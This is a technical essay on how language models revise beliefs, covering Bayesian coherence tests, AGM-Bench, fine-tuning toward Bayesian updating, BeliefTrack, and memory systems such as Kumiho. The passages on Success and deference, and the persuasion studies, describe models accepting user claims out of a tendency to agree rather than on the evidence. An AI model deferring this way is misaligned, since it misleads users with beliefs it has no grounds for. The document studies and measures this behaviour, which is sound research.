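Falck and colleagues tested six models from the Llama, Mistral and GPT families, including GPT-4. When given 50 coin tosses and made to generate another 25, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian agent, although GPT-4 often did not. Violations were more common when the models generated 100 tosses. Most models also failed a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed one with short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, uncertainty shrank too slowly as the models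 were given more data.

They concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. They recognise that failures on long sequences are weaker evidence for this than failures on short ones, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step would do so at least once in 22 percent of 25-step sequences and 63 percent of 100-step sequences.

Later papers differ on how much the violations matter. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) finds no consistent evidence that language models make coherent predictions in practice. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue that a violation should be treated as a measurable loss rather than a simple refutation. They focus on a related failure, in which a model's prediction changes when the same examples appear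 in a different order. They trace this failure to the part of the model that encodes each word's position, and measure the resulting loss of predictive accuracy.

In these tests, the models' predictions were closer to a Bayesian agent's than to the observed frequencies, especially with little data. After two heads in two tosses, for example, the observed frequency of heads is 100 percent, but the Bayesian agent predicts 75 percent. So a model can usefully approximate a Bayesian agent and still fail a test that an exact one must pass. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's successive answers to one question, without assuming that the order of the answers is irrelevant.

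### Predictable changes during reasoning

The same idea applies to ordinary questions. If an agent can predict that thinking about a question will make it more confident, it should already be more confident. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had another model estimate, from the text, how strongly a model favoured an answer before and after reasoning. Across many questions, they then fitted the line

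change in belief = M × initial belief + constant.

M should be zero for a Bayesian agent. If it is 0.1, beliefs that start at 0.8 rise by 0.06 more, on average, than beliefs that start at 0.2.

M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject in which models reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on decisions about academic papers and 0.103 on questions of value. Telling models to think critically reduced it only slightly overall. Forecasts were less accurate when M was higher.

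A coherent reasoner can also get a positive M, because this method averages over a sample of real questions, whereas Falck and colleagues averaged over continuations that the model generated itself. A Bayesian agent whose initial probabilities were too cautious would tend to become more confident as it considered good evidence, and would get a positive score. But the score's link with inaccurate forecasts suggests that initial caution is not the whole explanation.

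Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *The α-Law of Observable Belief Revision in Large Language Model Inference*, instead look for a formula that describes how models revise. From 4,975 problems, they report that models change the probability of each candidate answer i according to

log q₁(i) = α[log q₀(i) + log b(i)] + c,

where q₀ and q₁ are the old and new probabilities, b is the evidence from checking the answer, α is an exponent and c is a constant. If α is 1 and b measures how well each answer fits the evidence, this is Bayes' rule. They prove that repeated revision is stable only if α is below 1.

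Suppose one answer starts four times as probable as another, and the evidence favours it by 2 to 1. Bayes' rule makes the odds 8 to 1, but with α = 0.8 they become about 5.3 to 1. If the model applies the same evidence repeatedly, the odds grow without limit under Bayes' rule, whereas with α = 0.8 they approach 16 to 1 from any starting odds. This stops the model from becoming certain by recounting the same evidence, but it also gradually erases the effect of the starting odds.

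### Success and deference

AGM-Bench's high Success scores are its hardest results to interpret. A model may say that the server is down because it treats the message as evidence, or because it tends to agree with the user. AGM requires acceptance in both cases, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

The wording of the test can add to the problem. If a prompt tells the model to assume the message is true, the model only has to suppose it, and few dispute that Success holds for supposition. A model can reason from such an assumption and still refuse to assert it as fact in another conversation.

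Persuasion research studies how models respond when users press a claim. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) compares how different persuasive strategies affect six models over several turns, with questions about facts, medicine and social bias. It cites recent evidence that persuasion can lead models to adopt false claims. *BeliefShift* (2026) distinguishes change caused by external evidence from drift caused by the model's own bias without new information, and proposes an index of sensitivity to evidence to separate them.

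A tester could make this distinction in the server case by keeping the claim the same and changing the reason for believing it. The technician has just inspected the server in one conversation, but in the other has not checked it and only repeats the claim more forcefully. If the technician would insist just as strongly whether or not the server was down, the repetition is not evidence, and Bayes' rule leaves the probability unchanged. A model that accepts the claim in both conversations gets full marks for Success, while one that accepts it only after the inspection loses marks, even though a credibility-limited rule would permit that response.

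Asking about a claim's consequences can also help show whether a model has accepted the claim or is only repeating it. A deferential model might repeat that a server is down and then recommend a repair plan that relies on that server. But a model can pass this test and still abandon the claim when challenged, as Slocum and colleagues found for facts stated in a prompt.

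## Training a system to follow a norm of belief change

The tests described so far use existing language models, which their developers trained mostly for other purposes. Developers can also train a network directly to follow a norm of belief change. For Bayes' rule, there is a mathematical argument about what ideal training would produce.

### Why prediction across many tasks leads to Bayes' rule

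In meta-learning, a network trains on many short tasks drawn at random, so that it learns how to learn within each one. Suppose that in each task, a program picks a coin's bias at random and tosses the coin ten times, and the network predicts each toss from the earlier ones. The network never receives the bias. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it can store what it learns about a new coin only in its memory, which starts in the same state for every coin.

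Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why such a network comes to approximate Bayesian prediction. After each toss, the network incurs a penalty of −log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Let P(θ) be the probability that the program picks task θ, and P(τ | θ) the probability that task θ produces the sequence τ. If the network gives τ the probability π(τ), its expected penalty is

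−Σ P(τ) log π(τ), where P(τ) = Σ P(θ) P(τ | θ).

The first sum runs over sequences and the second over tasks. The penalty is lowest when π(τ) = P(τ) for every sequence. The network then predicts each outcome of the next toss with the probability P gives it after the earlier tosses, as a Bayesian agent with the prior P(θ) would.

A network can learn to make the same predictions as Bayes' rule because of how its training sequences are sampled. If all biases are equally likely, the coins that land heads twice in a row are mostly biased towards heads, and three quarters of the training sequences that begin with two heads continue with a third. A prediction of 0.75 therefore gives the lowest penalty, which matches the ideal observer's formula, (2 + 1)/(2 + 2). Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory units on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. Its internal states formed a grid much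 like the one a Bayesian program would use to count heads and tails.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the argument on fourteen tasks whose optimal solutions they could compute. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. Across ten training runs per task, each starting from different random weights, the networks ended up behaving almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agent.

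In the prediction tasks, the training objective has a unique optimum for every sequence that can occur. But the designer chose the distribution of tasks, and that distribution is the prior, so two designers who draw coins from different distributions will train different Bayesian predictors.

### Outside the training distribution

The argument assumes that the network can represent the optimal predictor, training finds it, and there are enough samples. It also weights each error by the probability of the sequence preceding it, so errors after rare sequences count little and errors after impossible ones do not count at all.

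A change in the kind of coin can therefore cause two problems. One is that the network still follows Bayes' rule but with the wrong prior. Suppose a network trained on coins of every bias is used on coins that are all nearly fair. After eight heads in ten tosses, it gives the next toss a 0.75 chance of landing heads, whereas an observer who knew the coins were nearly fair might say 0.53.

Suppose a network has trained only on two-headed and two-tailed coins, and it receives a head followed by a tail. No training sequence contained both, so training did not directly shape the next prediction. Bayes' rule gives no result either, because the input had probability zero. The network still outputs a number, which depends on its architecture, its initial weights and the side effects of training on other sequences. Ortega and colleagues note that accuracy in situations absent from training depends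 on how well the network generalises, especially for sequences longer than those in training. In Mikulik and colleagues' examples, networks trained on 20 steps still performed well over 30.

Networks that behave alike can also differ internally. A Bayesian program that counts tosses is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a trained network may end up in a different state after each sequence. This doesn't matter while both states lead to the same predictions, but training doesn't guarantee that they still will on longer sequences.

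### Fine-tuning on a Bayesian assistant's guesses

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models to update in a Bayesian way. A model acts as a booking assistant for five rounds. In each round, it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There are 624 possible simulated users, each with fixed preferences that the model has to infer.

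With only 624 possible users, the researchers could build an exact Bayesian assistant that starts by treating them all as equally likely. It recommended the right flight 58 percent of the time after one round of feedback and 81 percent after five. The three models they chose for training stayed at 36 to 38 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing.

They then fine-tuned copies of each model on ten conversations per user. In one version of the conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it made the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table shows accuracy after the last round for Gemma 2 9B. Training used only flights, so the other two rows measure transfer.

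| Task | Before fine-tuning | Taught with correct answers | Taught with Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| shopping for real products | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same ranking on all three tasks, although Qwen's two fine-tuned versions were only three points apart on the shopping task. After training on Bayesian guesses, the models matched the Bayesian assistant's recommendation about 80 percent of the time.

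Given Ortega and colleagues' argument, it is surprising that training on Bayesian guesses worked better than training on correct answers. Training on correct answers is a form of meta-learning, because each user is a sampled task and the model has to predict that user's choices. A model that minimised the expected penalty and recommended the most probable flight would be at least as accurate as the Bayesian assistant. The models trained on correct answers were much less accurate, so an objective whose optimum is Bayesian does not ensure that training reaches that optimum. A likely reason is that each correct answer shows what one user chose, whereas the Bayesian guess takes into account every user who fits the evidence.

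Exact Bayesian updating was not always best. When 500 people replaced the simulated users, the models trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses outperformed the assistant. The assistant assumed that people's choices matched the preferences they had stated, which was not always true.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared the two fine-tuned versions of Gemma more closely. Reordering the evidence, which should make no difference to a Bayesian agent, did not significantly change either model's agreement with the Bayesian assistant. Neither did making one of the user's choices random. Making three choices random lowered agreement for both models, as the researchers had predicted.

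Both models passed these consistency checks but still differed. The model taught with Bayesian guesses matched the assistant's recommendation 84 percent of the time, and the other matched it 69 percent of the time. When they departed from the recommendation, the first model gave the assistant's last choice an average probability of 17 percent, and the second gave it 26 percent. The researchers also used simple detectors to read each model's beliefs about the user from its activations. Transferring these beliefs from the first model to the second improved the second model's recommendations, but not to the first model's level, so the models differ both in their beliefs and in how they act on them.

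### Rewarding correct belief states

A model can learn from a score instead of imitating a teacher. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called BeliefTrack, in which a program can compute the correct beliefs after every message. Its two tasks are finding a hidden rule about triples of numbers and finding a fault in an electrical circuit. The model receives a list of candidate answers and must report after each message which remain possible.

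Suppose the candidate rules are "the numbers ascend", "they sum to more than 10" and "they span at most 5". The model is told that (3, 8, 1) breaks the hidden rule, which eliminates the second candidate. It is then told that (1, 2, 9) obeys the rule, which eliminates the third. If this is later corrected, and (1, 2, 9) breaks the rule after all, the model should drop "the numbers ascend" and restore "they span at most 5".

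The benchmark counts three kinds of failure. In a failed stay, the model changes its answer after redundant evidence. In a failed update, it doesn't reach the right answer after a correction. In a failed isolation, it answers correctly on its own but answers incorrectly when the messages also contain irrelevant pressure, such as a confident claim that a wrong candidate is correct.

Xu and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a higher reward more likely. If the model reports the set Ŝ and the correct set is S, the reward is

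|Ŝ ∩ S| / |Ŝ ∪ S|,

the number of candidates in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In the example, a model that kept both remaining rules after the correction would earn 1/2. Partial credit matters. When Qwen3.5-9B trained on the number task, its average failure rate over all the tests fell from 65 to 18 percent with this reward, but only to 31 percent when the reward required an exact match.

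The table gives that model's failure rates. A test case counts as a failure if the model fails in any of three attempts. The training cases and test cases used different hidden rules and faults, and the training cases never included irrelevant pressure.

| Version of the model | Number task: stay, update, isolation | Circuit task: stay, update, isolation |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | 47%, 60%, 84% | 43%, 63%, 95% |
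| told in the prompt how to track beliefs | 49%, 69%, 81% | 47%, 64%, 81% |
| trained on the same task | 6%, 8%, 19% | 12%, 16%, 16% |
| trained on the other task | 31%, 34%, 42% | 20%, 21%, 35% |

The isolation figures come from only 43 cases per task, but the improvement is large, and some of it carries over to a task and a kind of distraction that training did not include. Scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge barely changed.

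BeliefTrack removes the choices that AGM leaves open, so every step has one correct answer. Ordinary evidence only eliminates candidates, as in expansion. When a message conflicts with an earlier one, the new message specifies which record to replace, and the program recalculates everything from the remaining records. The agent's state is in effect a list of evidence, so it needs no plausibility ordering.

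The isolation test also depends on what the designers count as an input. If they counted the assertion "the correct rule is that the numbers ascend" as an input, Success would require the model to believe it. They classify such assertions as noise, and the model learns to ignore them. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter too much might ignore legitimate corrections from users.

### Axioms as training objectives

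Other researchers reward consistency in agents that carry out long tasks. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains one model to maintain a description of the situation and another to act on it. The first model's reward averages four scores, one of which measures whether each change in the description is logically consistent with the latest observation. The model can therefore offset an inconsistent update with a higher score on another measure. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) uses the consistency of an agent's beliefs to guide learning in household and shopping simulations, where a reward at the end of the task is often too sparse to correct mistakes along the way.

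A developer could train a system by penalising violations of the AGM axioms. Many of the axioms constrain how two responses relate, so a program could detect violations without knowing the correct response to either input. For example, it could revise two copies of a model with logically equivalent inputs and penalise any difference between the results.

In the server case, however, all thirteen rules would incur no penalty, so a model could reach a perfect score with full-meet revision and lose its belief about the backup. To prevent this, the developer would have to reward particular answers about the backup, chosen using knowledge of servers or a specified rule such as Dalal's. A developer who trains on axioms therefore has to make the same additional choice as one who writes a rule by hand.

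### How many tests would identify the rule

Even when a developer has chosen a rule, training and testing cover only some inputs, while the axioms apply to all of them. As an easy case, suppose a system satisfies AGM perfectly and always gives the same response to the same input. Its initial belief set is true in exactly one world. Each test input is true in exactly two of the other worlds, and the tester learns which of the two remain possible after the revision.

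With two basic statements, three such inputs determine which of the thirteen rules the system follows. With ten, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 worlds, so 1,023 have to be ranked. If the ordering has no ties, it is one of 1,023! possibilities, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 1,023. Each test then has two possible results, so k tests can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orderings. The tester therefore needs at least

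log₂(1,023!) ≈ 8,759.01,

or 8,760 tests in the worst case. Allowing ties only adds more possible orderings, so the minimum still holds. A cruder calculation, which treats each test as having three possible results and counts all orderings with ties, gives a minimum of 5,868. It is also valid, but weaker.

A tester can come close to 8,760 tests by adding worlds to a ranked list one at a time. The tester compares each new world with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This takes at most 9,207 tests in total.

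These figures assume that the tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier responses. A benchmark with a fixed list of such inputs would need to include every pair of worlds, which is 1,023 × 1,022 / 2 = 522,753 tests. Two orderings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring worlds give different responses only to that pair, so a benchmark that omits the pair cannot distinguish them.

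A larger input can reveal more than a pair can. The tester could first rule out only the world the system believes in, which reveals the most plausible of the others. The tester could then rule that one out too and continue down the ranking. Without ties, 1,022 inputs are enough. But after each input, the tester may have to ask about all ten statements to find out which world the system now accepts, or up to 10,220 questions in total. With pairs, the tester needs only one question per input, about a statement on which the two worlds differ.

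All of this identifies the rule for only one belief set. AGM allows every other belief set to have its own ordering, and with ten statements there are about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ consistent belief sets.

### Passing the tests and still differing

If we don't assume that a system satisfies AGM, it can pass every test in a sample and still violate an axiom on an untested input. Suppose the assistant keeps believing q when it learns ¬p, keeps believing p when it learns ¬q, and concludes that only the server is down when it learns that exactly one of p and q is false. These responses fit a single ordering. If it instead learns only that at least one of p and q is false, AGM requires it to conclude again that only the server is down. A trained assistant might conclude that both are false, and the earlier tests would not have revealed this.

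Of the 189 rules that satisfy the first six axioms, 91 match some ordering on six of the seven inputs that contradict the assistant's beliefs, but only 13 of those also respond correctly to the seventh. With ten statements, about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ inputs contradict the assistant's beliefs, and a system could respond incorrectly to any of them.

Random testing can estimate how often a model fails, but it does not establish that the model satisfies an axiom. If a model passed all 2,400 scenarios in a benchmark the size of *AGM-Bench*, and the scenarios were an independent random sample, a tester could be 95 percent confident that the model fails fewer than about 1 in 800 scenarios of the same kind. That may be enough for a product whose users send similar messages, but the estimate may not hold for other kinds of messages.

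Two systems that satisfy every AGM axiom can also differ on untested inputs. Suppose two assistants have both passed tests in which they kept q on learning ¬p and kept p on learning ¬q. Three of the thirteen rules fit these responses. If an alarm then indicates that exactly one of the server and the backup has a problem, one assistant may send the technician to the server and the other to the backup. More training on the same two inputs would not bring them into agreement.

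### Whether simplicity or architecture narrows the choice

Someone might reply that this argument treats all the rules that fit the data as equally likely, whereas training favours some over others. Ortega and colleagues give the example of the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. The formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 produces these numbers and continues with 29, but nearly everyone expects 5. If training similarly favours simple patterns, a modest sample might be enough to predict a network's behaviour outside it.

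Architecture could also reduce the number of tests. If a network could rank worlds only by adding a fixed penalty for each changed statement, its ordering for ten statements would depend on ten numbers, and a tester would need far fewer than 8,760 inputs to identify it. The network would satisfy Parikh's relevance axiom for this belief set as long as every penalty was positive.

This reply is reasonable, but a preference for simplicity is not enough to produce a good rule. Full-meet revision uses the simplest ordering, which ranks all the worlds the agent has ruled out equally. Simplicity also depends on the choice of basic statements, as the results of Dalal's rule did. A preference built into a network therefore adds another assumption to the axioms, and the developer may not know what that assumption is.

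The experiments offer some support for the reply. Mikulik and colleagues' networks converged on the same behaviour from different starting weights. Language models trained on flights applied some of what they had learned to hotels, and those trained on number rules applied some of it to circuits. But the experiments also show that architecture alone does not determine what a system learns. Qiu and colleagues' two versions of Gemma had the same architecture and starting weights, and differed only in the answers they learned from. Xu and colleagues used the same starting model and reward for both of their tasks, yet on the number task the model failed to keep a correct answer in 31 percent of cases after training on circuits, compared with 6 percent after training on number rules.

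Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a single correct answer, so it does not show which rule a network learns when the norm permits several. The exception is Mikulik and colleagues' bandit tasks, where several strategies can be equally good. But the researchers compared agents' rewards instead of their individual choices, so networks with different optimal strategies would have looked the same.

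A more direct test would be to train many copies of a network, from different random starting weights, on examples that all thirteen rules answer the same way, and then give each copy the three inputs that identify its ordering. If nearly all the copies had the same ordering, that would be good evidence that architecture or simplicity determines which rule a network learns when the axioms allow several.

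## A specified revision rule placed around a language model

A developer can avoid training a revision rule by keeping an assistant's beliefs in a database, as explicit statements, and writing a procedure that revises them. A language model then translates between the database and ordinary text. Suppose the technician writes, "The main server has been down since Sunday." The assistant handles the message in five steps:

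1. The model extracts a record from the text, such as "main server, status: down".
2. The system looks for stored records that conflict with it, here "main server, status: up".
3. A written rule determines which records to give up.
4. The system saves the new record and usually keeps the old one, marked as out of date.
5. When someone asks about the server, the system retrieves the relevant records and adds them to the model's prompt.

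Several recent systems follow this plan. *Struct-Searcher* (2026) describes a search agent that keeps its hypotheses in a graph, expands its beliefs when evidence supports a hypothesis, and revises them when evidence refutes one. StateGraph, the memory system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), matches each new record with an old one about the same thing and sorts the pair into one of seven classes, including duplicate, update, explicit conflict and temporary exception. It then follows recorded dependencies to find other beliefs that have lost their support, as Doyle's truth maintenance system did.

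### Belief bases

A database like this is a belief base, a set of statements that is not closed under logical consequence. The agent also believes whatever follows from the base, but it drops a derived belief once its supporting statements are removed. Almeida and Casals explain that AGM's closed belief sets are usually infinite, so an agent with limited resources cannot use them without modification. They argue that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough to implement in real agents.

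Abe's base {p, q} and Bob's base {p, p ↔ q} have the same logical consequences, but they lead to different responses to ¬p. To give up p, an agent looks for the largest parts of its base that do not imply p. Abe's only such part is {q} and Bob's is {p ↔ q}, so each has a single possible response. Explaining this difference in AGM requires a different plausibility ordering for each agent.

The storage format does not determine every revision. Suppose the server assistant stores p (the server is up) and q (the backup is current) as separate beliefs. Seven inputs contradict these beliefs, and the format determines the assistant's response to five of them. The other two are "exactly one of p and q is false" and "at least one of p and q is false". For each of these, the assistant can keep p, keep q, or keep neither.

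A designer can settle them by giving each stored statement a priority. If p has the higher priority, the assistant keeps p in both cases, and its rule is one of the thirteen that AGM allows. If the priorities are equal and the assistant drops both statements, the rule violates Superexpansion. After the assistant learns that at least one statement is false and drops both, adding ¬p does not restore q, but if it had learned ¬p directly, it would have kept q.

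Unlike a closed belief set, a base also allows an agent to add new information before removing anything. A base containing p, ¬p and q still differs from one containing only p and ¬p, so the agent can store a conflicting message and resolve the conflict later. In one version of this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls semi-revision, the agent adds the input, then restores consistency by giving up either the input or some of its earlier beliefs.

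### The cost of exact revision

Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision as generally co-NP-complete, which makes exact revision infeasible for large applications. Every known method for solving co-NP-complete problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Even checking whether some stored statements imply another is this hard.

Choosing what to give up can be harder. In 1992 Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob studied how hard it is to decide whether a given statement follows from a base after a revision. For most of the methods they considered, the problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than co-NP. There may be exponentially many ways to revise, and each may require a hard check. Suppose a base contains twenty pairs of unrelated statements, and the agent learns that at least one statement in each pair is false. There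 are then 2²⁰, or about a million, largest sets of statements it could keep. Dalal's rule is easier to compute because a program can first find the smallest number of changes by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers.

Researchers have proposed approximate operators, as well as "anytime" algorithms, which can stop early and return the best answer found so far. Almeida and Casals say the effect of such approximations on the theory's guarantees is still poorly understood.

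Agent-memory systems can avoid most of the computation that revision requires by not checking what their statements jointly imply. Suppose a database contains "payroll runs only on the main server" and "payroll ran this morning", and then receives "the main server has been down since Sunday". Any two of these statements are compatible, so a system that compares records only in pairs will store all three, even though they can't all be true.

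### What Kumiho proves

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) gives a detailed formal account of Kumiho, a commercial memory system. Each item in Kumiho's database, such as a user's colour preference, has a series of versions that never change, and a movable tag marks the current one. To revise an item, Kumiho adds a version and moves the tag. To give up a statement, it removes the tags from every version containing it, or hides the whole item from normal searches. The belief base is everything in the tagged versions.

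Kumiho revises an item in roughly constant time because it performs no logical inference. For the proofs, Park treats each combination of item, field and value as a basic statement, logically independent of the others.

| Axioms | Park's position | Condition the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Success, Inclusion | proved | none for single statements |
| Extensionality | proved | covers stored statements, not the original text |
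| Vacuity | proved | two values in one field must count as contradictory |
| Consistency | proved | no other tagged version may contradict the input |
| Relevance, Core-Retainment | proved | each item must hold only one statement |
| Superexpansion, Subexpansion | left open | |
| Recovery | rejected | items must hold several statements |

The condition on Vacuity comes from Park's example of a user who preferred warm tones and now prefers cool ones. If the two statements are independent, they do not contradict each other, so Vacuity requires Kumiho to keep both, but Kumiho drops "warm tones". This behaviour is sensible, and treating two values in the same field as contradictory would repair the proof. But Consistency would then fail if an older version kept its own tag, which Kumiho allows.

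Relevance and Core-Retainment are meant to prevent needless losses. Under Core-Retainment, an agent giving up α may drop a stored statement β only if β helps to imply α, meaning that some part of the base implies α with β added but not without it. The usual form of Relevance also requires that part of the base to include everything the agent keeps. Park's version omits this requirement, which makes the two axioms identical.

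Suppose one Kumiho item holds both "the server is up" and "payroll has run". To give up the first statement, Kumiho removes the tag from the version that contains both, which also removes the second. In Park's logic, the payroll statement cannot be used to infer anything about the server. Park counts the payroll statement's removal as relevant because the two statements share a version, but the axiom requires a logical connection. The proof works only if each item holds a single statement, which Park offers as an alternative to the default.

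Storing one statement per item also undermines Park's argument for rejecting Recovery. Park points out that adding the server statement again would not bring back the payroll statement stored with it. With one statement per item, removing the server statement removes no other statement, and Recovery holds. In this logic, the system either satisfies both Relevance and Recovery or violates both.

Removing a statement can satisfy Relevance but violate Recovery when another stored statement implies it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a base contains "the coin was tossed" and "the coin landed heads". The second implies the first, so giving up the first means giving up the second too, and adding the first again does not restore the second. This example is a better reason to reject Recovery than Kumiho's storage format.

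### What the experiments measured

Park tested the claimed axioms in 49 scenarios, including ten rapid revisions of one item and long chains of dependencies. Kumiho passed all of them. Each scenario starts with an empty database and checks the result of operations on it. The tests therefore show that the software carries out the intended operations, but not whether a language model extracts the right records from a conversation.

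Other tests measured the whole system's memory. LoCoMo-Plus contains 401 cases in which a model must connect a remark to something from an earlier conversation, such as linking a comment about desserts to a decision to quit sugar. Kumiho answered 93.3 percent correctly, compared with 45.7 percent for the best published baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro given the full conversations. When the benchmark's creators ran Kumiho themselves, it scored in the mid-80s.

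These scores are better evidence of good retrieval than of good belief revision. Kumiho scored 61.6 percent on 200 cases before Park added features such as indexing each memory under imagined future situations where it might matter. Park acknowledges that the original LoCoMo benchmark does not require a system to detect contradictions or replace old beliefs, and calls a test that combines question answering with correct revision "the critical missing evaluation".

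### Two records for one server

A revision procedure can satisfy every AGM axiom on its stored statements while the assistant as a whole does not. Suppose the assistant revises its database by Dalal's rule, which satisfies all eight axioms. The company's main server is also called the primary machine, but the model treats the two names as different machines and creates a separate record for each. Let a be "the main server is up" and b be "the primary machine is running".

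| Message | Record the model writes | Database afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The main server is up. | a | a, b unknown |
| The primary machine is running. | b | a, b |
| The main server is down. | ¬a | ¬a, b |

The database entries ¬a and b are formally consistent, but together they mean that the same computer is both down and running, so the assistant's beliefs violate Consistency. They also violate Extensionality, because the database would contain a and ¬b if the last message had instead been the equivalent "the primary machine has stopped". The assistant's answer to a question about the server depends on which name the user chooses, much as edited models' answers can depend on the wording of a question.

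Protecting unrelated beliefs makes this worse. Dalal's rule and Parikh's relevance axiom both protect b because it shares no basic statement with the input. Full-meet revision would avoid the contradiction, but only because it would delete everything except ¬a.

The developer can repair this case by adding the statement "a if and only if b" and revising by each message together with that statement. But the model usually has to identify that the two names refer to one machine. If the developer tells the model to merge similar records more readily, it might make the opposite error and treat the main server and the mail server as the same machine, so that a message about one overwrites a correct record about the other.

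Park recognises this limit. The proofs apply only after the model has written its records, and nothing guarantees that the model will record equivalent sentences in the same way. Even a low error rate matters in a memory that lasts for months. If a model files each message correctly 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 36 percent chance of filing fifty messages without a mistake.

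### What else the model decides

Conflict detection also depends on the model. In the payroll example, a model might notice the contradiction if all three records appeared in its prompt, but the system first has to retrieve them together. If a recorded dependency links the payroll record to the server's status, Kumiho can list that record for review when the status changes. The agent then decides whether the payroll record still holds.

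The choice of which beliefs to give up can also be learned. Park leaves Superexpansion and Subexpansion open because Kumiho has no established priority ordering, and considers three possible sources for one: how recent a belief is, how many other beliefs depend on it, and how a language model scores it. These can produce different orderings. Suppose the assistant learned yesterday that the server was up and last week that the backup was current, and five other beliefs depend on the backup being current. If it now learns that at least one of the two beliefs is false, ordering by recency favours keeping the belief about the server, while ordering by number of dependents favours keeping the one about the backup. Park suggests using recency for preferences, supporting evidence for facts and model scores for inferences, but someone must then classify each belief.

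If the model supplies the scores or judges how reliable each source is, it also supplies the ordering that AGM leaves open. A written procedure can guarantee that the assistant gives up the statement with the lower score, but not that the scores are reasonable. Kumiho already uses a model in this way for periodic maintenance. The model reviews stored memories in batches and recommends which to hide, and by default the system hides no more than half of them in one run.

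Finally, the model has to use the revised beliefs. *Operative Contexts* distinguishes an agent's stored memory from the information that guides its behaviour, and warns that outdated information can guide an action without the user noticing. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes the related point that AGM is harder to apply when an agent also holds beliefs in summaries and model weights.

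In one example from Kumiho's own records, a user said that their favourite colour was blue, then corrected this to black two days later. Kumiho added the new version and moved the tag as intended. But a later search for "favorite color" returned both versions, with blue scoring 4.70 and black 3.27. The system relied on an instruction in the model's prompt to prefer the more recent memory. The model may still fail when retrieval works. In 21 of Kumiho's 27 failures on LoCoMo-Plus, the right memory was in the prompt, but the model ignored it or invented details around it.

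For simple questions, a developer could bypass the model at this step and display the current value straight from the database. The model would still have to work out which record the question was about, and a user who asked about the primary machine would still be told that it was running.
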